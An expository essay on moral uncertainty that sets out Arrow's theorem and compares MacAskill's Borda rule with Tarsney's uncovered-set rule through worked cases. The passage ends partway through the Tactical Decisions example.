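# Tarsney's "Normative Uncertainty and Social Choice": Arrow's Theorem and Voting Rules for Moral Uncertainty

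## Moral theories as voters, and what Arrow's theorem says about them

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is true, rather than about the facts of a case. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate it with Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows all the relevant facts about the nets, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. She therefore has to choose without knowing whether she must give the money away.

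One proposal is to let moral theories vote. William MacAskill defended it in the journal *Mind* in 2016, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney replied there in *Normative uncertainty and social choice* (2019). Tarsney also considers voting promising, but raises two objections to MacAskill's choice of the Borda rule, which scores each option by its place in each theory's ranking. He offers another rule, the McKelvey uncovered set, which works from head-to-head contests between options. Choosing a rule is hard because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in a theorem published in 1951, no method of combining rankings meets all of a short list of conditions that each look harmless on their own.

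### Why an agent cannot always take an average

The usual starting point involves no voting. An agent has a credence in each moral theory, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Each theory assigns each option a choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The agent can then average an option's choiceworthiness across the theories, weighting each theory by its credence:

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

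Here C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to Tᵢ. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, means choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted total choiceworthiness. MEC applies the standard treatment of factual uncertainty to moral uncertainty, and MacAskill and colleagues defend this with an example. Sophie is sure that eating a chicken is wrong if chickens are persons, but unsure whether they are. She cannot tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to find that out before she could decide whether to eat the chicken.

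The same book illustrates the rule with a rough calculation. Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries must give a large part of their income to the very poor. Suppose the stakes are ten times as high if he is right as if he is wrong and people may put themselves first. Then a credence of 0.1 in Singer's view is enough to make giving the better choice, since 0.1 × 10 is more than 0.9 × 1. The calculation assumes that "ten times as high" is meaningful both within each theory and between theories, which is often not the case.

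An ordinal theory only ranks options. Any numbers that keep the order represent it equally well, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent the same theory. In a cardinal theory, the relative sizes of the gaps between options also matter. The zero point and unit can change, as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratio of one gap to another stays the same. A utilitarian can use gambles to give these ratios meaning. If saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between saving two and saving nobody, then the gap between saving nobody and saving one equals the gap between saving one and saving two. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is plausibly ordinal. It holds that murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they see no sense in asking whether the gap between murder and lying is larger than the gap between lying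 and failing to help.

When moral theories only rank options, MEC's answer can depend on the numbers chosen to represent the rankings. Suppose an agent has 0.4 credence in an ordinal theory that ranks A above B, and 0.6 in another that ranks B above A. If we score the better option 2 and the worse 1 in both theories, B wins by 1.6 to 1.4. If we instead score A as 10 in the first theory, which represents its ranking just as faithfully, A wins by 4.6 to 1.6. Ted Lockhart, an early writer on the subject, proposed putting every theory on a common scale, with its best available option at the top and its worst at the bottom. Tarsney (2017) objected in the doctoral dissertation *Rationality and Moral Risk* that this solves the problem for an agent who believes some cardinal surrogate of the theory, but not for one who believes the theory itself.

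Cardinal theories raise their own difficulty, the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. A theory of rights forbids killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism requires it. Even if each theory specifies how much better one option is than the other, there is no obvious way to tell whether more is at stake according to the rights theory or according to utilitarianism. Some philosophers thought this problem defeated any attempt to weigh moral theories against each other. Edward Gracely concluded that such weighing is meaningless, so an agent should follow the theory most likely to be right.

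### Credences as votes

MacAskill's answer draws on social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one overall ranking. In his analogy, moral theories are the voters, their rankings of options by choiceworthiness are the voters' preferences, and a rule for acting under moral uncertainty is the voting rule. MEC corresponds to utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's utility. When social choice theorists lack comparable utilities to add up, they turn to voting, and an agent whose theories provide only rankings can do the same. The one adjustment is that each theory's vote counts in proportion to the agent's credence in it, because theories don't deserve an equal say.

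The voting analogy is also loose because social choice theorists generally assume that every voter provides the same kind of information, whereas a typical agent believes partly in cardinal theories and partly in ordinal ones, some comparable and some not. The analogy is closest in the simplest case, where every theory only ranks options, and Arrow's theorem applies most directly to that case.

A natural way to count is pair by pair. Option A beats option B when the agent has more credence in theories that rank A above B than in theories that rank B above A. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a judge, Julia, who is confident that a defendant is innocent, but if she acquits, a crowd will riot and people will die. She can convict (A), order a retrial (B) or acquit (C). She has 35% credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks A>B>C, 34% in a common-sense morality that ranks B>C>A, and 31% in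 a deontological (duty-based) theory that ranks C>B>A. The retrial beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31. A Condorcet method, named after the eighteenth-century Marquis de Condorcet, is any rule that selects the option that beats every other whenever there is one, so every Condorcet method selects the retrial.

Often no option beats every other. In Hiring Decision, a case from the same book, a manager called Jason has three applicants. A is a single mother with no other prospect of work, B is a recent graduate from a privileged background with the best qualifications, and C is a young black man from a poor background who has other options. Jason divides his credence among three views.

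| View | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory (compassion) | 30% | A > B > C |
| Non-consequentialism (qualifications) | 30% | B > C > A |
| Consequentialism (benefit to society) | 40% | C > A > B |

A beats B by 70 to 30, because the virtue theory and consequentialism both prefer A. B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each view ranks the candidates consistently. Holding the contests one after another doesn't help Jason, because who gets the job then depends on the order. If he compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, he hires C. If he starts with B and C, he hires A, and if he starts with C and A, he hires B.

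### The theorem

Condorcet knew about such cycles in 1785. Arrow asked which of all possible voting rules meet certain conditions, rather than examining rules one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions, and each is straightforward to interpret for moral theories.

Unrestricted domain requires the rule to produce a result for every combination of rankings the theories might give. The result must be a complete and transitive ranking of the options, which allows ties but not cycles. Weak Pareto requires the overall ranking to place A above B if every theory does. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, requires the overall ranking of A and B to depend only on how the theories rank those two options. Non-dictatorship forbids a rule under which one theory's strict preferences always carry over into the overall ranking, however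 the other theories rank the options. Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options and a finite number of voters.

Jason's three views are enough to show how the conditions conflict. Suppose a rule meets every condition except, perhaps, non-dictatorship, and that under it the virtue theory and non-consequentialism can together settle any pair on which they agree. Both rank B above C, so the overall ranking must too. If the overall ranking puts A below B, it follows non-consequentialism against both other views, which rank A above B. If it puts A level with B or higher, then by transitivity A is above C, and the ranking follows the virtue theory against both other views, which rank C above A.

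By IIA, the view that prevails in Jason's case must also prevail whenever each of the three views ranks that pair as it does there. The remaining conditions then extend its power to other pairs. Suppose the virtue theory can put A above C in the overall ranking even when both other views disagree. Suppose also that it ranks A>C>B, while both other views rank C above A and above B. The overall ranking puts A above C because the virtue theory settles that pair, and C above B because all three views agree. It therefore puts A above B, however the other two views rank A against B. Similar steps cover every pair. Weak Pareto guarantees that all the theories together can settle any pair on which they agree. Any group of two or more theories with this power can be divided to find a smaller group that also has it, and repeating this leaves a single theory, which is the dictator.

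This argument did not use the percentages in Jason's table. Arrow did not assume that voters count equally, so his theorem still applies to a rule that gives one theory ten times the weight of another. For any fixed set of credences, a rule that turns rankings into an overall ranking must break at least one of the five conditions.

### What a dictator is when the voters are theories

A "dictator" here is a theory whose power comes from the agent's own beliefs. Gracely recommended adopting the ranking of whichever theory has the most credence. This rule yields a complete and transitive ranking for every combination of views, it respects unanimity, and its ranking of two options never depends on a third. It therefore meets four of Arrow's conditions, but at Julia's credences it makes utilitarianism a dictator. If a single point of her credence moved from utilitarianism to common-sense morality,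 common-sense morality would be the dictator instead.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a paper on artificial agents, applies Arrow's conditions directly to a vote among moral theories. It says non-dictatorship requires that the outcome not reflect only the preferences of "a single, predetermined theory". If "predetermined" is read loosely, following one's favourite theory would pass, because nothing singles out that theory before the agent forms her credences. Arrow's condition is stricter, since it applies with the credences already in place. Julia's case supports the stricter reading, because her favourite theory would have her convict a man she believes innocent. Theories with 65% of her credence rank that option last, and she is certain that a retrial is at least second best.

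Pairwise majority also makes a theory a dictator once credence in it exceeds 50%. If Julia's credence in utilitarianism rises to 49%, the retrial still beats conviction by 51 to 49. At 51%, conviction beats both alternatives, even though the other 49% of her credence is in theories that rank conviction last. The remaining theories then matter only where utilitarianism is indifferent. The cycles also disappear, because the majority ranking follows the ranking of one theory.

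It is debatable whether this is a defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that Arrow's term "dictator" can mislead, since a committee member who always copies a neighbour's preferences could end up on the winning side of every vote while leading nobody. A theory with 51% of an agent's credence is different, because it prevails even when every other theory opposes it. But the agent has a reason to let it prevail, since she thinks it more likely true than false. Tarsney accepted in the dissertation that when more than half of an agent's credence goes to a merely ordinal theory, she must choose the option that this theory ranks first. For an agent who shares that view, non-dictatorship is too strong a requirement whenever one theory has a majority of her credence. This does not help Jason, who gives no theory more than half his credence. At his credences, pairwise majority has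 no dictator but fails to produce a ranking.

### The ways out

Hardly anyone would give up weak Pareto, since that means preferring an option that every theory ranks lower. The other conditions are easier to dispute, beginning with unrestricted domain. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem does not apply to moral criteria, because a criterion, unlike a person, can rank given options in only one way. This is a good reason not to require a rule to handle a version of utilitarianism that ranks more deaths above fewer. It helps less with Jason's case, where the cycle arises from the theories' actual rankings. Some versions of the theorem also need only one set of rankings. They replace IIA with the requirement that a rule treat two pairs of options alike whenever the voters divide over them in the same way. Critics object that this excludes considerations such as equality,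 which people's preferences may neglect. The objection is weaker for moral theories, because each theory's ranking already reflects whatever that theory counts as relevant.

Some disagreements between theories never produce cycles. Suppose Alice's theories differ only in how much they ask her to give, and each ranks sums lower the further they are from its ideal. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences follow a line like this and the number of voters is odd, pairwise majority voting never cycles and the middle voter's favourite wins. For Alice, barring exact ties, the winner is the sum favoured by the theory at the midpoint of her credence. Jason's applicants cannot be placed on such a line, because each comes last on one of his views.

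An agent might also ask for less than a complete and transitive ranking. Relaxing transitivity only for ties achieves little. Allan Gibbard showed that the rules this allows give power to an oligarchy, a group whose members prevail when they agree and can each veto a strict preference. But a person who has to act needs an option more than a full ranking, and Tarsney's uncovered set gives her a set of eligible options instead of an order from best to worst. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* finds significant problems with choosing by lottery, another possible way around the theorem.

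Richer information can help an agent avoid an impossibility result, but Amartya Sen showed that cardinal utilities are not enough unless they are also comparable between people. MEC has the same two requirements, so an agent who turned to voting because her theories don't meet them cannot avoid the result this way.

That leaves IIA, which, as the encyclopedia notes, surprisingly few people have tried to justify. MacAskill and colleagues think that Jason should hire C, because the three rankings are rotations of one another and the one with C at the top has the most credence. A Condorcet method can also choose C, because C's only defeat, 40 to 60, is the narrowest. But if the virtue theory ranked A last instead of first, B would beat both rivals and the same method would have to choose B. That switch from C to B violates IIA, because no theory's ranking of B relative to C would have changed.

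One of the better arguments for keeping the condition is that rules that violate it give voters a reason to misreport their preferences, for instance by ranking a favourite's main rival last. Moral theories cannot misreport, because the agent already knows how each one ranks her options. The economist Klaus Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, observes that with a single decision-maker, combining rankings is a question of rationality and not of political philosophy, so a condition that guards elections against manipulation needs some other defence here. MacAskill's Borda rule violates the condition, because its comparison of two options depends on how many others the theories rank between them.

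## Tarsney's two objections to the Borda rule

For each theory, the Borda rule scores an option by the number of available options the theory ranks below it minus the number it ranks above it. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, weights each score by the agent's credence in the theory and adds them up. The option with the highest total wins. Subtracting the number of options ranked above makes every theory's scores sum to zero, so a theory doesn't gain or lose voting power merely because it ranks some options equally.

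With three options and no ties, the option ranked first by a theory scores 2, the second 0 and the last −2. The totals for Julia, the judge who can convict, order a retrial or acquit, are as follows.

| Option | Utilitarianism (35%) | Common sense (34%) | Deontology (31%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: convict | 2 | −2 | −2 | −60 |
| B: retrial | 0 | 2 | 0 | 68 |
| C: acquit | −2 | 0 | 2 | −8 |

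The retrial wins, and MacAskill counts this in the rule's favour. If Julia followed her favourite theory, or chose the option most likely to be best, she would convict, because both methods ignore everything below a theory's first choice. Under the Borda rule, Jason would also hire C, as MacAskill thinks he should.

### Why the steps are equal

These two cases support many scoring rules, not only the Borda rule. A scoring rule awards fixed points for each position in a ranking, weights them by credence and adds them up. Suppose a first choice earns 1 point, a last choice 0 and a middle choice m. The Borda rule sets m at 1/2, but Julia's retrial wins whenever m is above 1/66, and Jason hires C whenever m is below 1. So neither verdict requires the Borda rule's equal steps between ranks.

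MacAskill chooses from this family because scoring rules satisfy Updating Consistency, which requires that raising one's credence in a theory never make the result worse according to that theory. A second condition, Cancellation, narrows the family to the Borda rule. It requires that all options be equally appropriate if, for every pair of options, the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. H. P. Young showed in 1974 that the Borda rule is the only scoring rule that meets the corresponding condition for elections.

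A three-option case shows why. Suppose an agent has 50% credence in a theory that ranks A>B>C and 50% in one that ranks C>B>A. Credence is evenly split on every pair, so Cancellation requires a three-way tie. A and C each come first on one theory and last on the other, so each totals 1/2. B comes second on both and totals m, so all three tie only if m is 1/2.

### Turning ranks into amounts

Tarsney's first objection is that the Borda rule "cardinalizes" ordinal theories. If we put Julia's Borda scores into the formula for expected choiceworthiness, we get 0.68 for the retrial, −0.08 for acquittal and −0.60 for conviction, which are the totals in the table divided by 100. The rule is therefore MEC with rank positions used as choiceworthiness. Under utilitarianism, it treats the gap between conviction and a retrial as equal to the gap between a retrial and acquittal, although a merely ordinal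 theory doesn't define the size of either gap.

In the dissertation, Tarsney argues that this is non-arbitrary only if "hidden" cardinal values lie beneath the rankings. Human voters often have such values. A voter who ranks six candidates between two others probably cares more about the difference between those two than a voter who ranks them side by side, so counting ranks is a rough way to estimate strength of preference. Nehring likewise describes the Borda approach as imputing the intensity of preferences from rank. But a purely ordinal theory has no intensities to estimate. Tarsney asks why an option that comes third from last should score exactly twice as much as one that comes second from last. The factor of two depends on counting only the options ranked below, and it disappears if we also subtract the number ranked above. Both methods still assume equal steps between adjacent ranks,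 and that assumption needs defending.

In a variation on Julia's case, she abandons the deontological theory and has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks conviction first, a retrial second and acquittal third. Her other 40% is in common-sense morality, which ranks a retrial first, acquittal second and conviction third. Under the Borda rule, a retrial beats conviction by 80 to 40. But if the law rules out acquittal, conviction wins by 20 to −20. Whether Julia convicts therefore depends on whether acquittal is available, even though both theories rank it below a retrial.

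Hidden cardinal values could explain this. Common-sense morality ranks acquittal between a retrial and conviction, while utilitarianism ranks nothing between them. If the theories have hidden cardinal values, that is some evidence that the choice between a retrial and conviction matters more according to common-sense morality. If both theories are ordinal, acquittal's position provides no such evidence. In *Vive la Différence?*, a later paper on combining theories that provide different kinds of information, Tarsney says that the rule's sensitivity to irrelevant alternatives is plausible only if the theories have hidden cardinal values.

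### Can the rule do without amounts?

A defender of the Borda rule can reply that it doesn't need distances between ranks, because head-to-head contests give the same totals. In the original case, the retrial beats conviction by 30 percentage points and acquittal by 38, for a total score of 68. The calculation uses no amounts except credences, which are cardinal on anyone's view. MacAskill compares the rule to a tennis tournament in which one player beats everyone, but only in final-set tiebreaks. A second player loses to the first by two points but beats everyone else in straight sets. The Borda rule favours the second player because it counts the points won in every match. MacAskill admits that it isn't obvious who should win.

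This reply shows that one can state the rule without mentioning amounts of choiceworthiness, but it does not explain why the margins should be added together. In the 60–40 version of Julia's case, the retrial loses to conviction by 20 points but wins overall because it beats acquittal by 100 points, while conviction beats acquittal by only 20. In tennis there is a reason to count a crushing win over a weak opponent, since points reflect how well someone plays. It is harder to see why a retrial's unanimous win over acquittal should make up for losing to conviction, unless the margins also reflect something about the options beyond their order.

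Young's result offers a better defence, because Cancellation mentions only pairs of options and credences. Kelly and Qi (2018), in *Balancedness of Social Choice Correspondences*, derive the Borda rule from another condition that doesn't mention magnitudes. Suppose one voter ranks x immediately above y and another ranks y immediately above x. If both voters swap the two and change nothing else, the set of winners must stay the same. For a fixed number of voters, the Borda rule is the only scoring rule that satisfies this condition. One swap might happen at the top of a ranking and the other at the bottom, so x is sure to gain as many points as it loses only if the difference in points between neighbouring ranks is always the same. The condition requires these equal steps but doesn't justify them, so a defender still has to explain why every swap of neighbours should count the same.

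MacAskill gives a reason for accepting Cancellation. In the 50–50 case, some people will think that B is the best choice because it is never worse than second. MacAskill calls this the ordinal equivalent of risk aversion, and argues that anyone who is risk-neutral when maximizing expected choiceworthiness should be risk-neutral here too. But risk neutrality depends on amounts. A risk-neutral gambler is indifferent between £50 for certain and a coin toss for £100 or nothing because £50 is halfway between the two prizes. The same gambler would prefer a certain £90 to the toss, and the toss to a certain £10. So a risk-neutral agent should be indifferent between B and A only if B lies halfway between the best and worst options. An ordinal theory only ranks the options, so it can't tell us whether B does, and the analogy supports Cancellation only if we already treat rank positions as amounts.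 MacAskill and colleagues repeat the argument in their 2020 book, but they don't discuss the charge of cardinalization in their chapter defending the Borda rule.

Someone could accept Cancellation without the analogy, on the ground that evenly balanced contests give no reason to prefer any option. The Borda rule also has other attractive properties that concern only the order of options. Tarsney notes that it is the only scoring rule that never selects an option that loses every head-to-head contest and never ranks an option last if that option wins every contest. Tarsney also concedes that the charge of arbitrariness is "hard to make stick", since philosophers can produce some argument for almost any norm. But these arguments for the Borda rule single it out only for someone already committed to a scoring rule. They do not show that a genuinely ordinal ranking should be turned into points.

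The cardinalization becomes explicit when an agent has credence in both ordinal and cardinal theories. MacAskill's method then treats Borda scores like the choiceworthiness values of a cardinal theory and rescales every theory's scores to have the same variance (the average squared distance from their mean). Tarsney objects that an ordinal ranking has no variance. Rescaling can also give extra weight to a theory because it ranks bad options as equal. Tarsney imagines a million options and ten ordinal theories that agree on which hundred options are worth considering. Nine theories rank the remaining options in fine detail, while the tenth, with 1% of the agent's credence, ranks them all as equal. Rescaling magnifies the tenth theory's preferences among the good options, and Tarsney concludes that its favourite must win.

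That conclusion depends on how one scores ties. If we number the ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on, rescaling magnifies the tenth theory's preferences about 500,000 times relative to the others, and its favourite wins. If we instead score each option by the number of options below it minus the number above it, rescaling magnifies them about 58 times. The theory's favourite is then no longer sure to win, but the theory still has over a third of the total weight in choosing among the good options, with only 1% of the credence.

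### Two ways to flick a switch

Tarsney's second objection concerns how to count options. MacAskill discusses the problem using an example from the philosopher Graham Oddie. A runaway train is heading for five people. Sophie can do nothing (A), flick a switch that diverts the train towards one person (B), or push a large man onto the track to stop it (C). She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks B>C>A, 30% in a simple Kantianism that ranks A first and B and C equal, and 30% in a more sophisticated Kantianism that ranks A>B>C. Under the Borda rule, flicking the switch wins with a score of 50, compared with 40 for doing nothing and −90 for pushing the man.

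Suppose Sophie can flick the switch to the left or to the right, with the same effect, and every theory ranks the two equally. Doing nothing now beats one more option on the Kantian theories, which have 60% of her credence, and loses to one more on utilitarianism, which has 40%, so its score rises by 20 to 60. Each way of flicking the switch stays at 50 because the two tie. Under the Borda rule, Sophie should now let five people die, only because there are two ways to flick the switch. MacAskill says that the objection would be "devastating" if it succeeded.

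The problem is familiar from elections, where voting theorists call near-identical candidates clones. Nehring's *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (2018) finds the Borda rule highly and implausibly sensitive both to clones and to the inclusion of options that everyone ranks below some other option. Acquittal is an option of the second kind in the 60–40 version of Julia's case. Elections at least have an official list of candidates, whereas an agent has no such list of options and could divide almost any action into finer ones by specifying the hand she uses or the second at which she moves.

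### Giving each option a size

MacAskill's solution is to give each option a size, using a measure. A measure is a function that assigns non-negative numbers to regions of a space so that the sizes of a region's separate parts add up to the size of the whole. Area, for example, is a measure on land. Here the space contains everything the agent could do, and each option is a region of it. An option's score on a theory is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of the options ranked above it.

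If Sophie's three options each have size 1/3, flicking the switch wins by 16.7 to 13.3. Dividing that option into flicking left and flicking right divides its size too, perhaps into 1/6 each. The options that doing nothing beats or loses to still have the same total size, and left and right don't count against each other, so none of the scores change. The measure also allows for infinitely many options. If those below a given option have sizes 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, their total size is 1/2.

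MacAskill leaves the choice of measure open. The candidates include a uniform measure over the positions and velocities of all particles, one based on the length of the shortest description of a possible world, and the probabilities an agent would assign before seeing any evidence. He thinks the choice matters little in practice, because people have an intuitive sense of size. For example, picking up a cup covers more possibilities than picking up a cup of whisky at 2 a.m. on a particular date.

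Tarsney replies in the *Mind* article that there may be no natural measure that keeps irrelevant empirical features of a situation from affecting the result. Sophie's case can illustrate the worry. Let a, b and c be the sizes of doing nothing, flicking the switch and pushing the man, with a total of 1. Doing nothing scores 20(b + c) and flicking the switch scores 70c − 20a, so flicking the switch wins only if c is greater than 2/7.

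| How the options count | A: do nothing | B: flick the switch | C: push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three options, counted equally | 40 | 50 | −90 |
| Four options, counted equally | 60 | 50 for each way | −160 |
| Sizes 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 13.3 | 16.7 | −30 |
| Sizes 3/8, 3/8, 1/4 | 12.5 | 10 | −33.8 |

Whether Sophie should flick the switch to save the five therefore depends on the size of the option of pushing the large man, which no theory ranks above flicking the switch. If size is measured over particle positions, it could depend on how much room there is to stand beside the man. If it is based on prior probabilities, two people with identical moral beliefs could have to act differently because one of them started out thinking that people are more likely to push strangers. These facts are morally irrelevant on all of Sophie's theories. Relying on an intuitive sense of size doesn't help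 either, since nobody can intuit whether pushing the man takes up a third of the possibilities or a quarter.

The repair also works only when every theory ranks the divided options exactly equal. With the sizes in the last row of the table, doing nothing wins. Suppose flicking the switch is divided into flicking it left and flicking it right, each with size 3/16, and utilitarianism slightly prefers left because the switch squeaks less. Flicking it left now scores 17.5 and beats doing nothing, which still scores 12.5. This trivial preference reverses the decision because the rule adds the full size of the less preferred option to the score of the preferred one.

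The measure also weakens the defence against the cardinalization charge. Once options have sizes, the step between two neighbouring options equals the sum of their sizes, so the steps are no longer equal. Cancellation doesn't help to choose the sizes, because all the scores are zero when every head-to-head contest is tied, whatever the sizes are. Young's result singles out the Borda rule among rules whose points depend only on an option's position, and the modified rule is not one of them. An agent who adopts the measure therefore has a different rule for every way of assigning sizes, and the theories' rankings provide no basis for choosing between these rules.

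One could calculate the scores over all possible options, not just those the agent can choose now. Removing acquittal from Julia's choices would then not affect the scores. Tarsney grants that sensitivity to irrelevant alternatives is arguably unproblematic for a rule of this kind. But the measure becomes even more important, because the comparison between conviction and a retrial now depends on the total size of all the options that each theory ranks between them. Tarsney doubts that anyone can define such a measure in a principled and general way without "wildly implausible practical conclusions". In 2020, MacAskill and colleagues still recommended the Borda rule for ordinal theories, and they named sensitivity to how one individuates options as one of two objections that the rule has to meet.

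Nehring suggests deriving the weights from the preferences themselves. The Borda rule compares each candidate with every other option and weights those options equally, but well-chosen unequal weights can stop clones and inferior options from distorting the result. For Sophie, the weights would depend on her credences and her theories' rankings, so the space beside the large man would no longer matter. But the weights could then change whenever her credences did. When the weights are fixed, raising her credence in a theory can only help the options it ranks higher against those it ranks lower. That guarantee was MacAskill's main reason for choosing a scoring rule, and it no longer follows when the weights can change.

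## The uncovered set, Tarsney's alternative

Tarsney keeps the head-to-head contests between options but drops the scores. Leaving ties aside, X *covers* Y when X beats Y and every option that beats X also beats Y. The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers, and an agent who follows Tarsney's rule may choose any of them.

Losing a contest is therefore not enough to rule an option out. Duggan's *Uncovered Sets* (2011) gives an equivalent test, the two-step principle. When there are no ties, an option is uncovered if, for each rival, it beats either that rival or something that beats that rival. Suppose B beats A, but A beats C and C beats B. Anyone who rejects A because it loses to B has the same reason to reject B in favour of C, and then C in favour of A. If B covers A, no option both beats B and loses to A, so A cannot be defended in this way.

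Covering cannot form a cycle, even though majority preferences can. Suppose X covers Y and Y covers Z. Anything that beats Y also beats Z, and X beats Y, so X beats Z. Anything that beats X also beats Y, and therefore beats Z. So X covers Z. An agent who repeatedly moves from an option to one that covers it can never return to an option she has left, because that option would have to cover itself. With finitely many options, she must eventually reach one that nothing covers.

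The definition uses only the winner of each contest, so it assigns no points to ranks and does not turn ordinal theories into cardinal ones. It also respects unanimity. If every theory ranks X above Y, then any theory that ranks a third option above X ranks it above Y too. Any option that beats X therefore also beats Y, so X covers Y.

### Ties

Theories often rank options as equal, so the definition has to allow for ties. Tarsney uses the definition that the political scientist Richard McKelvey developed in 1986. It says that X covers Y when X beats Y, every option that beats X also beats Y, and every option that beats or ties with X also beats or ties with Y. Gillies's older definition omits the third condition, and Bordes's omits the second.

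The choice of definition can matter even with three options. Suppose Jason, the manager with three applicants, has 50% credence in the virtue theory (A>B>C) and 25% in each of his other views (B>C>A and C>A>B). A beats B by 75 to 25, B beats C by 75 to 25, and A and C tie. On Gillies's definition, A covers B because nothing beats A, so Jason may hire A or C. On Bordes's definition, A doesn't cover B, because B beats C while A only ties with C, but B covers C, so Jason may hire A or B. On McKelvey's definition, he may hire any of the three.

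Duggan gives a six-option example in which the Gillies and Bordes sets have no member in common. McKelvey's set always includes both, which can seem too permissive. In Jason's new situation, for example, B and C remain eligible even though nothing beats A and the slightest extra credence in the virtue theory would leave A as the only choice.

### Julia, Sophie and Jason

In the original case of Julia the judge, a retrial beats both conviction and acquittal. Since nothing beats a retrial, it covers the other two and is the only option she may choose. The same reasoning applies whenever one option beats all the others, so the uncovered set is a Condorcet method.

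In Sophie's case, doing nothing beats both flicking the switch and pushing the man by 60 to 40, so the rule tells her to do nothing. The margins and the answer stay the same if she can flick the switch left or right, even if utilitarianism slightly prefers left because the switch squeaks less. More generally, dividing an option into versions that have the same results against everything else never changes which of the other options are uncovered, so the rule needs no measure of how large each option is. The answer may be unwelcome, though, because Sophie lets five people die however we describe her options, whereas the Borda rule at least tells her to flick the switch when there is only one way to do it.

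Jason's original credences produce a cycle in which no applicant covers another, so he may hire any of them, whereas the Borda rule selects C. With three options and no ties, the uncovered set always contains either a single winner or all three options, so it can narrow down a cycle only when there are more than three options.

One could defend this indecision by saying that Jason's theories don't settle who should get the job. But the rule also ignores how close the contests are. Suppose he has 49% credence in consequentialism, 26% in the virtue theory and 25% in non-consequentialism. C loses to B by only 51 to 49 and beats A by 74 to 26, while A beats B by 75 to 25. All three are still eligible. If his credence in consequentialism rises by two points, C becomes the only eligible applicant. Jason could take account of these margins without treating any theory as cardinal, because they are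 differences in his credence.

### Fifty-one per cent

The rule is also insensitive to minority views. If Julia has 51% credence in utilitarianism (A>B>C) and 49% in common-sense morality (B>C>A), conviction is her only eligible option. The Borda rule gives a retrial 98 points and conviction 4, and would favor conviction only if her credence in utilitarianism exceeded two-thirds.

Many people will find the Borda rule's answer more humane, because a retrial is certain to be at least second best, while theories with almost half of her credence rank conviction last. But treating second place as a smaller loss than last place turns ranks into amounts again. An agent who accepts that her theories only rank options has little basis for overruling the majority, even if the verdict is uncomfortable. If she finds the verdict unacceptable, she may have reason to doubt that her theories are merely ordinal.

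### Theories that leave options incomparable

Some theories may not rank every pair of options. Suppose an agent is certain of a theory that ranks A above B but holds that C is incomparable with both, so that C is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to either of them. If we calculate Borda scores as before, A gets 1, C gets 0 and B gets −1. The Borda rule therefore selects only A, even though the theory doesn't rank A above C. The uncovered set contains both A and C. The theory counts for neither side when two options are incomparable, so C ties with both A and B. A covers B, and no other option is covered.

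Approval voting is a recent proposal for such cases. Each theory approves some options, and the winner is the option whose approving theories have the most total credence. In the example, the theory could approve A and C. This is simpler than either of the other rules, but somebody has to decide how far down its ranking each theory approves. If each of Julia's three original theories approves only its first choice, conviction wins with 35%, but if each approves its top two, a retrial wins with 100%. A ranking doesn't determine which options are good enough to approve, so approval voting also needs information that an ordinal theory may not contain.

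### Raising credence in a theory

MacAskill's main objection to Condorcet methods is that they violate Updating Consistency, the condition that raising credence in a theory must not make the result worse according to that theory. The objection rests on a theorem that Hervé Moulin published in 1988. With at least four candidates and 25 voters, every Condorcet method that always picks a single winner will produce some elections in which a voter gets a worse result by voting than by staying at home. Voting theorists call this the no-show paradox. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, used a program that tests logical formulas to lower the threshold from 25 voters to 12. They also found a Condorcet method that avoids the paradox with four candidates and up to 11 voters.

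Those small numbers don't protect an agent who has only a few theories, because we can divide her credence into as many equal parts as we like. A theory with a quarter of her credence is like 3 voters out of 12 or 25 out of 100. Adding a voter who shares a theory's ranking is like raising her credence in that theory and shrinking her credence in the others proportionally.

Theories don't act strategically, so MacAskill and colleagues object for a different reason. They hold that when all the theories are ordinal, only the options' ranks and the agent's credences should matter. They say it would be perverse if raising the agent's credence in a theory that ranks option A above option B made A less appropriate than B.

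In their example, Tactical Decisions, a military commander called Jane has to take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital to distract the enemy (A), which kills ten civilians but spares every soldier. She can bomb an ammunition factory (B), which kills ten engineers and leaves 90 soldiers alive on each side. She can make no pre-emptive attack (C), which leaves 75 soldiers alive on each side. Or she can arm her soldiers heavily (D), in which case 95 of them survive and none of the enemy's do.

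| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5/16 | 5/20 | A > B > C > D |
| Partialist consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | D > A > B > C |
| Mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | D > A > C > B |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | 4/20 | B > C > D > A |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | 1/16 | 5/20 | C > D > B > A |

Jane hears new arguments for the last theory, and her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 5/20. The contests change as follows, counted in sixteenths before the rise and in twentieths after it.

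| Contest | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 11–5 | A wins 11–9 |
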